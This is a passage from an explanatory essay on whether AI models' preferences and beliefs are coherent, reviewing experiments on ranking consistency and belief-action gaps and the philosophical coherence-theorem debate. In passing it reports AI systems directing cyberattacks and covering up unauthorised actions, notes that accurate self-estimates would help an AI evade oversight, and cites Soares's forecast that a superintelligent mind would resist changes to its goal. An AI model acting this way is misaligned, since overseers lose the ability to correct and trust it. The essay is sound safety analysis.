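where θ*ᵢₖ* is the score of item *i* in ranking *k*, and α*ₖ* is the share of choices that amount to a coin toss. More rankings will always fit old data better, so they tested this model on pairs they had left out. In most cases it predicted those choices as well as or better than a single ranking with noise. The gains were largest for the moral dilemmas and the half-lives.

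The number of rankings needed varied widely between models and tasks. Gemma 4 31B needed one for the moral dilemmas but the equivalent of about three for the jokes. DeepSeek-R1 14B needed almost five for the dilemmas, although that figure is rough because the method became unreliable at five rankings in trials on artificial data. People's answers to the dilemmas also split between rankings. The main one, with 59 per cent of the weight, favoured protecting children and pregnant women, while another, with 26 per cent, favoured protecting doctors and executives.

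Alternating rankings cannot be the whole explanation, since Gemma 4 31B broke the rule for a single noisy ranking even on tasks where one ranking fit best. Noise that affects similar items together could also look like several rankings, and Chawla and colleagues could not tell the two apart. They also did not check the rankings against the models' written reasoning or internal activity.

The factual questions show that a model's choices can alternate because its beliefs do. In its main ranking of the 50 cities, DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver 41st by population. In two other rankings, which together had 41 per cent of the weight, it put Denver third, almost level with New York. The rankings differ because the model has conflicting information about Denver and relies on different parts of it in different attempts, not because it wants Denver to be large. Similarly, a model that sometimes prefers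 to repair a pump and sometimes to replace it may have a fixed aim but a changing estimate of how long the repair will last.

How long a ranking lasts also matters. If one ranking governs a whole conversation, each copy of the model could pursue a consistent aim while different copies disagree with each other. If the ranking changes with every choice, a single copy could undo its own work. The experiment doesn't show which of these happens, because each choice came from a separate prompt. Whether either kind of conflict would keep an AI from seeking power is a separate question.

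### Investments and hotel rooms

Language models' preferences can be very consistent in a narrow domain. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between investments without reasoning first, giving them only each investment's expected return and standard deviation. The models' choices contained almost no cycles, and they reliably favoured an investment with a higher return and lower risk.

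The strength of the models' preferences was less stable. How much a model favoured one investment over another could change when the list was reordered or when a third investment, worse than both, was added. Buchanan and Foster could detect these shifts in open models because they read the scores a model gives to "A" and "B" before the software picks one. The shifts rarely changed the order of preference and affected the choice only when the model was nearly indifferent.

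Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether six models are also consistent in judging how strongly a customer prefers one item to another. The researchers described the customer's tastes and asked about flights, apartments and hotel rooms in two ways. One question asked for the most the customer would pay for an item. The other presented two items with their prices and asked how much the second price would have to change for the customer to have no preference between them.

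Suppose a model estimates that the customer would pay up to $350 for a flight that costs $300, and up to $450 for one that costs $420. The $300 flight leaves the customer $50 better off and the $420 flight $30, so the $420 flight would have to cost $20 less to be equally attractive. If the model instead answers that the $420 flight could cost $40 more and still be as attractive as the other, its two methods recommend different flights.

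Ford and colleagues averaged 15 replies to each question and looked for the set of values that best fitted all of a model's answers. For flights and apartments, the typical remaining error was 2 to 6 per cent of the price, depending on the model. For hotels it was 19 to 45 per cent, but the hotel test covered only three rooms. The two kinds of question gave reliably different results in 42 to 88 per cent of comparisons, but the recommended choice clearly reversed in only 2 to 13 per cent.

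These are a model's estimates of a customer's preferences, so the inconsistency is in its beliefs about the customer and not necessarily in its own goals. A travel agent with consistent goals can still misjudge what a client would pay for a sea view. The errors matter to anyone who lets an AI spend money on their behalf. Ford and colleagues did not ask people the same questions, so it is unclear whether the models were less consistent than their customers would have been.

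### From stated choices to conduct

The models' answers in these experiments had no consequences. Consistent answers are evidence of a goal only if the same preferences guide the model when it has real tools and a task to finish.

Language models' preferences may not always be consistent across contexts. Companies train models to have a certain character, partly so that they will behave well in situations the training did not cover. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also mentions incidents in which Claude and other AI systems directed cyberattacks at real people and systems, or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. A model could give consistent answers about honesty in the kind of conversation its training covered and still behave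 differently during a long programming task.

Researchers at Anthropic found that training a model on examples of good behaviour was often not enough to make it behave well in unfamiliar situations. Its behaviour in those situations improved more when they trained it to explain why some actions are better than others, or trained it on fuller descriptions of its character. So the narrowness that Lindsey describes may be partly a result of how developers have trained their models so far.

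Models trained on the same examples of behaviour can also adopt different values. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that this could happen when the models were first given different documents about how they should behave. Two pump controllers, for instance, might learn from the same examples to shut down vibrating pumps, after one was given documents on how shutdowns protect workers and the other documents on how they protect machinery. The controllers would give the same answers to any questionnaire about ordinary shutdowns, and both might be consistent. But if a vibrating pump were keeping water out of a tunnel with people inside, the first controller would leave it running and the second would turn it off.

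## When do models act against their own beliefs and goals?

If a controller puts the chance of a fault at 0.3 and has the right costs but still leaves the pump running, it has failed to act on its beliefs and goals. This kind of failure is hard to demonstrate in a language model, because researchers have to establish what the model believed and wanted without relying on what it did. Two studies from October 2026 tried to do this. Okcu and colleagues estimated a model's beliefs from its internal activity and its goals from its past choices. Yamin and colleagues, in their training study, stated the costs in the prompt and asked the model for its beliefs.

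### A maze with a locked door

Okcu and colleagues tested gpt-oss-20b, an open model with about 20 billion parameters, on a nine-by-nine maze drawn in text. The model had to fetch a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step it saw the whole maze and whether it held the key, but not its earlier moves. It then reasoned and chose left, right, up or down. The researchers recorded 3,194 decisions over 200 runs. They also made the model choose a move before any reasoning, to see what reasoning changed.

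Probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a fact from a model's internal activity, estimated the agent's beliefs about which square it was on, whether it held the key, and whether the door was open. Together they gave a probability for every possible state of the maze. On states left out of the probes' training, the key and door probes were always right before the agent reasoned. The position probe identified the exact square only 35 per cent of the time, but its best guess was within one step of the correct square in more than 95 per cent of cases.

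They estimated its goals by inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from choices to the values that would explain them. Each state *s* gets a value *g*(*s*), and the agent is more likely to make a move if it leads to a state with a higher value:

P(move *a*) = e^(*g*(state after *a*)) / sum of the same term over all four moves.

The researchers adjusted *g* until this formula gave high probabilities to the moves the model had made. The formula treats the agent's mistakes as random.

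### Splitting the regret

Given a belief and a set of values, one can calculate the expected regret of an act, meaning how much worse it is on average than the best act in each possible state. For the pump controller, the right act costs nothing in either state, so expected regret equals expected cost. At a fault probability of 0.3, that is 2.7 for leaving the pump running and 0.7 for shutting it down. The 2.7 has two parts:

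- 2.0 is the belief–action gap, which the controller could have avoided by acting on its own belief.
- 0.7 is the value of knowing the true state, which even the best decision loses because the controller does not know whether the pump is faulty.

A controller that shuts down has a belief–action gap of 0 but an expected regret of 0.7. Okcu and colleagues calculated the same quantities for the maze, in the units of the inferred values.

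| Average over 3,194 decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief–action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the true state | 0.214 | 0.314 |

Reasoning cut the belief–action gap by about 43 per cent, but expected regret fell by only 15 per cent because the value of knowing the true state rose. The probes were also less accurate at decoding the agent's position after reasoning, identifying the exact square only 13 per cent of the time. The model's moves therefore fitted its apparent beliefs better even though those beliefs had become vaguer. A likely reason is that by the end of its reasoning the model has settled on a move and no longer needs a detailed map. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found such a shift in the same model,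 from broad spatial information towards information about the next move.

Misread positions do not explain the gap. In the 2,465 decisions where every probe was right both times, it still fell from 0.514 to 0.288.

The inferred values are a weaker part of the evidence. On states left out of the fitting, they predicted 29.2 per cent of the model's moves before reasoning and 45.2 per cent after, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. Because the values mispredict most moves, a move that disagrees with them may mean that the model failed to pursue its goal or that the researchers inferred the wrong goal. The researchers also fitted separate values before and after reasoning, then used each set to evaluate the same moves it was fitted to. Values that fit the moves better tend to make those moves look more sensible, so some of the fall in the gap may come from a better fit.

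Arghal and colleagues' results add to this doubt. In their mazes with a key and a door, gpt-oss-20b reached the goal in every run, and 98.7 per cent of its moves were the best available. If it did nearly as well in Okcu and colleagues' maze, the inferred values failed to capture much of a goal the model was pursuing competently.

Okcu and colleagues found that the model's internal activity held enough information to rank moves better than its own choices suggested. In a separate maze with four rooms, the same method, which predicts moves from that activity, predicted 45 per cent of the model's own moves. When the researchers trained it on a route-planning program's moves instead, it predicted 96 per cent of the program's moves. But the method learned to rank moves from the program's correct answers, and the model may never have computed that ranking itself.

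### Walking into a wall it can report

Researchers can identify some failures without inferring the model's values. In three decisions, the model moved towards a wall. When the researchers showed it the same maze and asked whether that direction was blocked, it correctly answered yes each time.

The three cases were chosen because they were failures, so they don't show how common the fault is. The researchers also asked about the wall in a separate query, which may have drawn the model's attention to a fact it did not use when it moved.

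In a larger test, researchers interrupted the model during its reasoning, made it choose a move, and asked it six questions about the current maze. The model's preferred move changed 682 times between these checks, but at least one of the six answers switched between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases. The model went from a best move to a worse one 161 times, and all six answers stayed correct in 66 of those cases. So the model often abandoned a good move without losing track of the facts the researchers asked about.

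A probe can also read information that has no effect on what the model does. To find out whether the information has an effect, researchers have to change it and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Okcu and colleagues found a place in the model's activity where they could read how firmly it had settled on a move. They edited the activity there to push the model towards a particular move, and succeeded 3.6 per cent of the time, no more often than with a random edit of the same size. Adding a sentence to the model's written reasoning, saying that its second choice was correct, worked far better. It changed the preferred move every time when the model was less than 70 per cent sure of its eventual move, and 62.5 per cent of the time when it was at least 95 per cent sure. The failed edits do not prove that the information has no effect, since other edits might have worked.

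Editing a model's internal activity did change its behaviour in another experiment. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B difficult factual questions with four answers and the option to abstain. They compared its activity when it was confident and when it was unsure, then added or subtracted the difference while it answered new questions. The model abstained on 66.5 per cent of questions when they pushed it towards low confidence and 7.0 per cent when they pushed it towards high confidence. Their measure of confidence included how strongly the model leaned towards abstaining, so the edit may have changed the decision directly as well as the belief behind it. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that models act on some of the information researchers can read from them.

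### The same evidence with different costs

Yamin and colleagues stated the values instead of inferring them. They took ten cases from each of 20 public datasets, covering subjects such as loan defaults, hospital readmissions and machine failures, and wrote a short description of each case. They paired each description with five pairs of costs and presented each pair in eight ways, including as an insurance premium, a bet, and a choice between a flat fee and a conditional payment. Only the costs and wording changed within a case, and the cost threshold determined the right action.

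A model's belief distortion error is the average shift in its probability once it is given the costs. Its belief-conditional decision error is the share of its decisions that contradict the probability in the same reply. Suppose a pump controller gives a probability of 0.3 from the evidence alone. If it gives 0.05 once it has the costs and leaves the pump running, it has a belief distortion of 0.25 but makes no decision error, because 0.05 is below the 0.1 threshold for stopping the pump. If it gives 0.3 both times and leaves the pump running, it has no distortion but makes a decision error.

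The researchers removed the part of the distortion that sampling alone would produce:

excess distortion = √(measured distortion² − sampling noise²).

With a measured distortion of 0.13 and noise of 0.05, for example, the excess is 0.12.

Researchers tested six small models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families, with 2 to 12 billion parameters. When the models had to answer immediately, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted their own stated probabilities, compared with about half if they had decided by coin toss. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on examples that paired each model's own estimate with the action that estimate implied.

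| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Decision error, answering at once | 25–50% | Lower in every test, but still 16–43% on unfamiliar types of payoff |
| Decision error, reasoning first (Gemma 12B, Qwen 4B and 9B) | 5–8% | Under 2% on familiar wordings |
| Excess belief distortion, answering at once | 0.16–0.24 | 0.02–0.12 |

To test whether the models had learned a general procedure, the researchers kept five subject areas out of training. When the models answered immediately, five of the six had a decision error in those areas within three percentage points of their error in familiar areas, and the sixth had a lower error in the new areas. The models had more trouble with new wordings, especially when training had left out a whole type of payoff, such as both betting and trading. For beliefs, new subjects caused more trouble than new wordings. They doubled or tripled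 the distortion, while new wordings added at most 0.02.

The models had therefore learned something more general than the training cases, but not the full rule. When they reasoned first, three of the six did worse on unfamiliar types of payoff than they had before fine-tuning. Someone who understood expected cost could apply it to bets and insurance without practicing each separately.

These results are weak evidence about frontier models. The three models in the middle row of the table already made few decision errors before fine-tuning when they could reason first. The earlier medical study by Yamin and colleagues also found only small mismatches between its strongest models' stated beliefs and their actions.

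### Larger models and the price of a mistake

Large models can also fail to act on their own confidence. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost λ points, and abstaining scored 0. A model should therefore answer only if its confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is 91 per cent for a penalty of 10 and 99 per cent for a penalty of 100. But the models almost always answered, whatever the penalty. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

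The researchers then used the rule to decide whether each model should answer, based on its stated confidence. On a set of very hard questions with penalties of 10 or more, all ten models scored higher. GPT-5-nano's average, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.688 to −0.004. All ten still scored below 0, the score for never answering. Most were badly overconfident, and a rule that relies on stated confidence cannot correct that.

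*Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in seven older models, among them GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were asked to bet on forecasting questions at market odds. Most could place a sensible bet on a fair coin. On the forecasting questions, no model bet on the side favoured by its own probability estimate in more than 79 per cent of cases. The models saw the market price only when they bet, so they may have revised their estimates at that point. But moving an estimate towards the market price is a reason to bet less, not to bet on the other side. Models with more accurate confidence were hardly more consistent.

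*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reached a more favourable conclusion. The researchers offered models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families nine programming contracts in a row, each paying $1 for working code and costing $1 for a failure. They chose the tasks so that each model could do about half of them. The models estimated their probability of success on each contract, then accepted or declined it. All were overconfident, but their decisions roughly followed their estimates. For each level of winnings so far, the researchers found the probability cut-off that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones, and these cut-offs correctly sorted nearly all the decisions.

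The cut-offs also reveal how a model values money. At a cut-off *p*, with winnings *w* and utility *u*, accepting and declining are equally good:

*p* × *u*(*w* + 1) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(*w* − 1) = *u*(*w*).

Suppose the cut-off is 0.7 when the model has won nothing, and set *u*(0) = 0 and *u*(1) = 1. Then *u*(−1) is about −2.3, so losing a dollar is about 2.3 times as bad as winning one is good. Every model's utility rose with its winnings, as expected of a rational agent, and every model was averse to risk.

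This is a lenient test. A model that accepted every contract would pass, because a cut-off of zero sorts all its decisions correctly. The penalty also never changed, so a model that always used a cut-off of 0.7 would look rational here but fail Wang and colleagues' test, where the cut-off should rise with the penalty. The two findings are therefore compatible, since models may act on how likely they are to succeed but give too little weight to the penalty for failure.

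The estimates and decisions may also have agreed because each model gave both in the same reply, and the estimate may already have reflected its willingness to take the contract. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had four models answer a question and rate their confidence before deciding whether to commit to the answer. The ratings were more closely related to that decision than to whether the answer was right.

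### What a repair changes

Making a system act on its beliefs helps its owners only if it has the goal they want. Suppose the probability of a fault is 0.3 and a pump controller chooses the wrong action, given its own beliefs and costs, one time in five. If its costs are right, its average cost is 1.1, and repairing its action selection reduces this to 0.7. If its costs are swapped, they favor leaving the pump running, and the controller shuts it down only by mistake. The average cost to the owners is then 2.3, and the same repair raises it to 2.7.

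| Controller | Owners' average cost with lapses | After repairing action selection |
|---|---|---|
| Right costs | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Swapped costs | 2.3 | 2.7 |

Yamin and colleagues trained models to follow costs stated in the prompt, which makes a model more useful to whoever writes the prompt. They did not test whether this training also makes a model better at pursuing its own goals. Training that rewards success might have that effect even if nobody intends to improve how the model chooses actions. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied models' failure to act on what they know, called the knowing–doing gap. Reinforcement learning on the models' own reasoning narrowed this gap in simple choice games and in noughts and crosses.

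Correcting a system's beliefs can also make it more effective. Barkan and colleagues point out that an overconfident AI would be worse at evading oversight or acquiring resources, because it would make attempts that fail and might be noticed. If models already act on their estimates of success, more accurate estimates would help them choose which attempts to make. In the contract experiment, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline more contracts after failing at some, and it earned more money, although it hardly improved at predicting which tasks it could do.

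Unlike fine-tuning, Wang and colleagues' repair puts the decision rule outside the model. If engineers use such a rule for the pump, the model supplies only the probability, and the engineers can read and change the costs in the code. But the rule governs only the decisions that pass through it, so a model that can also send commands straight to the pump can act on whatever costs it has learned.

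## Does greater capability force an AI's goals into order?

Language models' preferences are only partly consistent. Many writers on AI safety have expected this to be temporary, because inconsistent preferences can lead an agent to lose money for nothing, and a capable agent should notice and stop the loss. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), traces this idea to a 2007 paper in which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an agent can be exploited unless it can be described as maximising expected utility.

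### Paying to go round in a circle

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 to exchange what it has for something it prefers. If it starts with A, it will pay $1 to swap A for C, another $1 to swap C for B, and another $1 to swap B for A. It then has A again but is $3 poorer, and the trader can repeat the cycle. Philosophers call this a money pump. Cyclic preferences were rare in the largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested, but defenders of the money-pump argument extend it to other kinds of inconsistency.

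An agent that knows the offers in advance can escape this pump by reasoning backwards from the last swap. If it ever holds B, it will pay to get A, so buying B means ending up with A after paying 3 in total. It would rather keep C after paying 1, so it accepts the first swap and refuses the second. It has then paid 1 for something it prefers to A. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson sets a harder test, looking for situations in which an otherwise rational agent pays for something it could have kept for free, despite knowing in advance which choices it would face.

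Gustafsson gives an argument of this kind for each of four conditions on preferences. They come from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. One can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy all four:

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or values them equally.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
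- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C, and the same goes for any other odds.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between them is worse.

Advanced AI systems will presumably not throw resources away, so it seems that their preferences will satisfy the four conditions and that they will act as if they were maximising one utility function. Writers who accept this argument have typically added that such systems will seek resources and resist shutdown. In an appendix, Thornley quotes one such writer, who thought early work in game theory supported "the view that utility maximizers are inevitable".

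Thornley objects that nobody has proved this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem contains nothing about exploitation. Dutch book arguments do involve guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's probabilities, not its preferences. Writers also cite the complete class theorem, which is about avoiding any strategy that does worse than some alternative in some circumstances and better in none. But that theorem assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Money-pump arguments do connect exploitation with preferences, but they depend on assumptions about how the agent chooses.

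### A utility function for every behaviour

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, disputed a different step. He argued that even if an advanced AI maximises a utility function, an observer can infer nothing from this about what it will do, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a robot that only twitches on the floor maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to making exactly the movements it makes in each situation and 0 to anything else. Armstrong and Mindermann used the same construction to show that an agent's behaviour fits the goal of doing exactly what it does. The twitching robot has no goal in the ordinary sense, so maximising a utility function doesn't imply having such a goal.

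The same defence applies to the victim of the money pump, which perhaps wanted to hold C, B and A in turn and thought that was worth 3. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, compares this to a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline has not exploited the traveller, who wanted to spend some time in Paris. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* objects that Shah's argument misses a connection between the theorem's conditions and the pursuit of goals, but accepts the argument as technically sound.

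In a comment under Grace's essay, Shah accepted that the forecast works for an AI that cares about something fairly simple. He denied only that one can prove from intelligence alone that an AI must care about something. For instance, he questioned whether GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cared about anything.

The way developers train AI models may lead the models to pursue outcomes consistently. Developers train them on long tasks and reward the result, such as code that passes its tests. A model that edits a file, reverses the edit and then makes it again gets no extra reward for the repeated steps. This kind of training favours models whose actions work together to produce an outcome. That tendency comes from how companies build AI, and no theorem about preferences guarantees it.

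### Choosing with past choices in view

Thornley argues mainly against completeness, the assumption that rules out missing rankings like the one in the pump example, where a free spare gasket did not settle the choice. His own example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album.

Suppose an agent prefers the egg with £100 to the egg alone, but has no ranking between the album and either of these. It starts with the egg and £100. A trader offers the album in exchange for both, and then offers the egg alone in exchange for the album. The agent's preferences allow it to accept both offers, and if it does, it ends up with the egg but without the £100.

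The agent can avoid this by following the rule of never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. When it took the album, it turned down the egg with £100. It likes the egg alone less than that, so it refuses the second offer and keeps the album. This does not go against its preferences, because it does not prefer the egg alone to the album. The agent with circular preferences cannot follow the rule so easily, because after giving up A for C, it would have to refuse B, which it likes less than A, even though it prefers B to C.

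Thornley shows that following the rule never forces an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from the last one. Knowing the trades is a demanding condition. An agent might give up the egg and £100 for the album, lose the album in a fire, and find that everything still on offer is worse than what it turned down. Thornley answers that one can blame the agent's ignorance, so the loss need not show a defect in the agent's preferences.

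Doody holds in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* that agents with incomplete preferences are already vulnerable to money pumps. He and Thornley may both be right, because the agent's preferences permit the losing pair of swaps but its rule for choosing forbids them.

The rule relies on memory, which is a problem for an AI that runs as many copies. Suppose one copy has the egg and £100, another has the album, and the trader has a second egg. The trader gives that egg to the second copy for the album, then gives the album to the first copy for the other egg and the £100. Neither copy has broken the rule, because each made only one swap, which its preferences allowed. But the trader still has an egg and has gained £100 at the expense of the copies' owner. A trader who could deal with only one copy would have found nothing to exploit. One speaker in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's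 claims about markets* similarly argues that being unable to extract resources from a system shows only that it is agent-like "with respect to you".

Thornley's argument removes one reason to expect advanced AI to have complete preferences, but it does not show that those preferences will be incomplete. An agent that follows his rule can still have firm preferences about many things, including keeping its £100.

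### How strong is the pressure against waste?

Grace replies to Shah that the forecast never needed a proof, because inconsistency can make some kinds of behaviour less likely without making any of them impossible. She also distinguishes an AI's behaviour from the internal preferences that produce it. Two couples might be sitting in parked cars for different reasons. The first couple is happy to stay there, while the second is stuck because the partners disagree about whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. An observer could invent a utility function that fits either couple's behaviour, but the second couple has a reason to resolve their disagreement and will probably drive off when they do.

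Her AI example is an assistant that buys a gym membership for $5 a week. It then accepts an upgrade to $7 that adds morning classes, followed by a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 a week and has lost the morning classes it paid extra for. If it wanted exactly this series of purchases, it has made no mistake. But if it wants both a good membership and to save money, and weighs the two differently in each decision, it is wasting a dollar a week by its own standards.

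Grace describes three ways in which such waste could lead to more consistent preferences. The assistant might notice the problem and correct itself, its makers might correct it or select a better version, or less wasteful assistants might outcompete more wasteful ones. She expects these processes to produce something close to the original preferences. For example, a creature that treats a red ball as worth anything between ten and fifteen blue balls will probably settle on about twelve. It is unlikely to end up wanting to ride a dolphin or twitch in a particular sequence, although either preference could be consistent. The resulting assistant should also pursue its goals more forcefully, because it no longer undoes its own work.

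Some odd preferences are consistent, which gives the AI no internal reason to change them. For example, an AI might value a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on other days. Its owner may still want to change this preference. An owner who refuses to pay $13 for a red ball will be annoyed if the AI buys one for $15 on a Tuesday.

Grace does not claim to know how strong the pressure is. She points out that people are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years. Many still break the independence condition in the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles. Language models can follow the rules of probability much better when related questions appear in one prompt, which suggests that they can correct inconsistencies when the questions are in front of them together. But a model that gets the same questions in separate conversations has no chance to compare its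 answers.

The pressure also depends on how much an agent loses through the inconsistency. Suppose an agent loses $3 a day to a money pump and would have to spend $500 to sort out its preferences. It would take 167 days to recover the money. If the agent could instead use the $500 to raise its earnings by $50 a day, it would do better to put up with the pump. Greater capability can therefore reduce the pressure, because a capable agent often has better uses for its effort. An agent with plans for the next century has more reason to sort out its preferences early.

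In the comments under Grace's essay, she and Shah found that they largely agreed. Grace distinguished an AI that weakly has goals, meaning it has some drive towards something at least some of the time, from one that pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. Both accepted that there is pressure to move from the first condition to the second, but neither knew how strong it is. Shah doubted whether an intelligent system must have even weak goals.

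Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected that nobody has explained what it means for a real agent to maximise expected utility. He compared utility to the health points of a character in a computer game, who dies when they reach zero. One could prove theorems about health points, which are clearly related to health. Daniel Kokotajlo, also an AI researcher, answered that a theory of health points would be very useful to doctors deciding whom to treat first. Ngo agreed, but said it would mislead anyone designing an artificial liver, because a liver's health depends on cells and tissues that a single score leaves out. Similarly, a utility function might summarise an AI's choices well without helping engineers understand the instincts, concepts and desires that produce them.

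### Minds that sort themselves out

Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, thinks greater capability will eventually force an AI's goals into order. He expects the first advanced minds to be made of badly connected, makeshift parts, with no single part that holds the goal. He thinks such a mind will resolve its conflicts as it reflects on them, and that by the time it is fully superintelligent it will at least behave as though it had a particular goal. The goal will depend on details of how the mind reflects, which its makers may not be able to predict. By then, he expects, the mind will not let anyone change the goal.

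Suppose an AI that runs a plant has one drive to keep output high and another to spare the pumps from wear. It installs extra pumps in weeks when the first drive is stronger and removes them in weeks when the second is. Both drives would be better satisfied if the AI stopped going back and forth. One drive might suppress the other, or the AI might settle on a fixed compromise, such as running the extra pumps only when orders exceed a certain level. Either change would end the waste, but the plant's owners could get very different results.

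In *Contra “Strong Coherence”* (2023), DragonGod doubts that capable AIs will end up maximising one fixed utility function. People and animals do not, and DragonGod suggests that their values are better understood as influences that depend on context. For example, fear influences people on a cliff edge and playfulness influences them among friends, and neither has to serve a higher goal. DragonGod asks whether readers would take a pill that turned them into maximisers of a simple utility function. Most people would presumably refuse, because they would stop caring about many of the things they value now.

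One commenter there proposed a middle position, that agents will tend to resolve the conflicts they notice among things they care about but will not turn themselves into maximisers in every area, because that would go against their existing preferences. In the plant, the AI would stop installing and removing the same pumps, but it would not have to decide how much pump wear to accept for a better relationship with the owners. Another commenter objected that an AI with changeable values might still build a separate system that maximises something. DragonGod replied that nobody knows how to design a competent system of that kind. Soares's forecast goes further than the money-pump arguments support, since they give an agent a reason to end conflicts that waste its resources but not to merge all its aims into one.

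### Optimizers among dynamical systems

Hägele and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect less order. A dynamical system is anything whose present state determines what it does next, either exactly or by fixed odds. A language model is one, because the text so far determines the probabilities of the next token. An optimizer is a dynamical system that keeps moving towards a better value of a fixed objective. Hägele and colleagues point out that optimizers have measure zero among all dynamical systems, meaning they are a vanishingly small fraction of them.

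A machine with ten possible states, ranked from best to worst, illustrates the idea. A rule fixes which state follows each one, and there are 10¹⁰ possible rules. The machine counts as an optimizer if its best state leads back to itself and every other state leads to a better one. The second-best state then has one permitted successor, the third-best has two, and so on, up to nine for the worst. So 1 × 2 × … × 9 = 362,880 rules make the machine an optimizer, or about one in 27,600. With three states, the share is 2 in 27, and it shrinks quickly as states are added. Hägele and colleagues expect the same difficulty to grow as models acquire a wider range of states and actions.

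RobertM answered with a reply written by Claude Opus 4.5. Systems that produce grammatical English or do arithmetic also have measure zero, yet language models do both. Developers train a dynamical system towards useful behaviour rather than picking one at random, so the share of all possible systems that are optimizers is little evidence of what training will produce.

Sohl-Dickstein agreed that almost every interesting property has measure zero, and said his point was that developers have to work hard for all of them. That is a reasonable warning against assuming that optimization comes automatically with intelligence. But if the argument applies equally to grammar, arithmetic, optimization and having the right goal, it cannot show which of them training will produce first.

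A second part of the argument is that random errors accumulate along a series of actions unless something corrects them. Suppose each step pushes a system off course by a random amount, typically 1 unit in either direction. After 100 steps it will typically be 10 units away, because independent errors grow with the square root of their number. If the system removes half of its deviation before each step, it will typically stay about 1.2 units away however long it runs. How far capable models drift therefore depends on whether they learn to correct their errors. Hägele and colleagues note that correction is often impossible in the real world, where many actions are irreversible.

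RobertM also points out that AI companies are working hard to build systems that solve difficult problems over long periods. Sohl-Dickstein replied that the companies are working to reduce total error and put no meaningful pressure on how it divides into bias and variance. He expects smarter models to act more like optimizers of what they were trained to achieve. He wants to know whether their remaining failures will come from pursuing the wrong outcome or from pursuing no consistent one.

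Reducing the total error can still change how it divides between bias and variance. If scattered mistakes spoil most long tasks, training on those tasks will reward models that make fewer such mistakes. The same training creates no pressure to remove a wrong goal that produces good results during training, because that goal adds nothing to the measured error. This would favour consistent pursuit of goals, including some that nobody intended. Bias fell faster than variance in the small models trained to imitate an optimizer, which is evidence against this, but those models had no rival goal to learn.

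### Two meanings of coherence

Some of these arguments seem to conflict because "coherence" can mean either pursuing one goal or having parts that do not work against each other. Sohl-Dickstein's survey questions may have conflated the two meanings. In the discussion under RobertM's post, one commenter gave two examples in which capability rises while the parts fit together less well than they could. The commenter suggested that Google was more coherent when it had fewer than ten employees, although it is far more capable now. The other example was a reader who learns some theorems from a textbook without seeing how they relate to the rest of mathematics, and who can then solve more problems but has a less integrated understanding.

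The arguments bear on the two meanings differently.

| Argument | Pursuing one goal | Parts that do not work against each other |
|---|---|---|
| Money pump for circular preferences | Gives no reason to expect it | Gives a reason to expect it |
| Shah's twitching robot | Shows that a utility function does not imply it | Does not address it |
| Thornley's rule | Removes one reason to expect it | Shows how an agent can avoid waste without a complete ranking |
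| Grace's pressure from waste | Gives some reason to expect more forceful pursuit of existing goals | Gives a reason to expect it, of unknown strength |
| Soares's forecast | Predicts it for superintelligence | Predicts it as a mind resolves its conflicts |
| Hägele and colleagues on dynamical systems | Shows that it takes effort to produce | Does not address it |

An agent could satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions and still have many goals in the everyday sense. Like the hospital that always trades money against lives at the same rate, it would give a trader nothing to exploit.

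## Which faults in an AI's beliefs would stop it from taking power?

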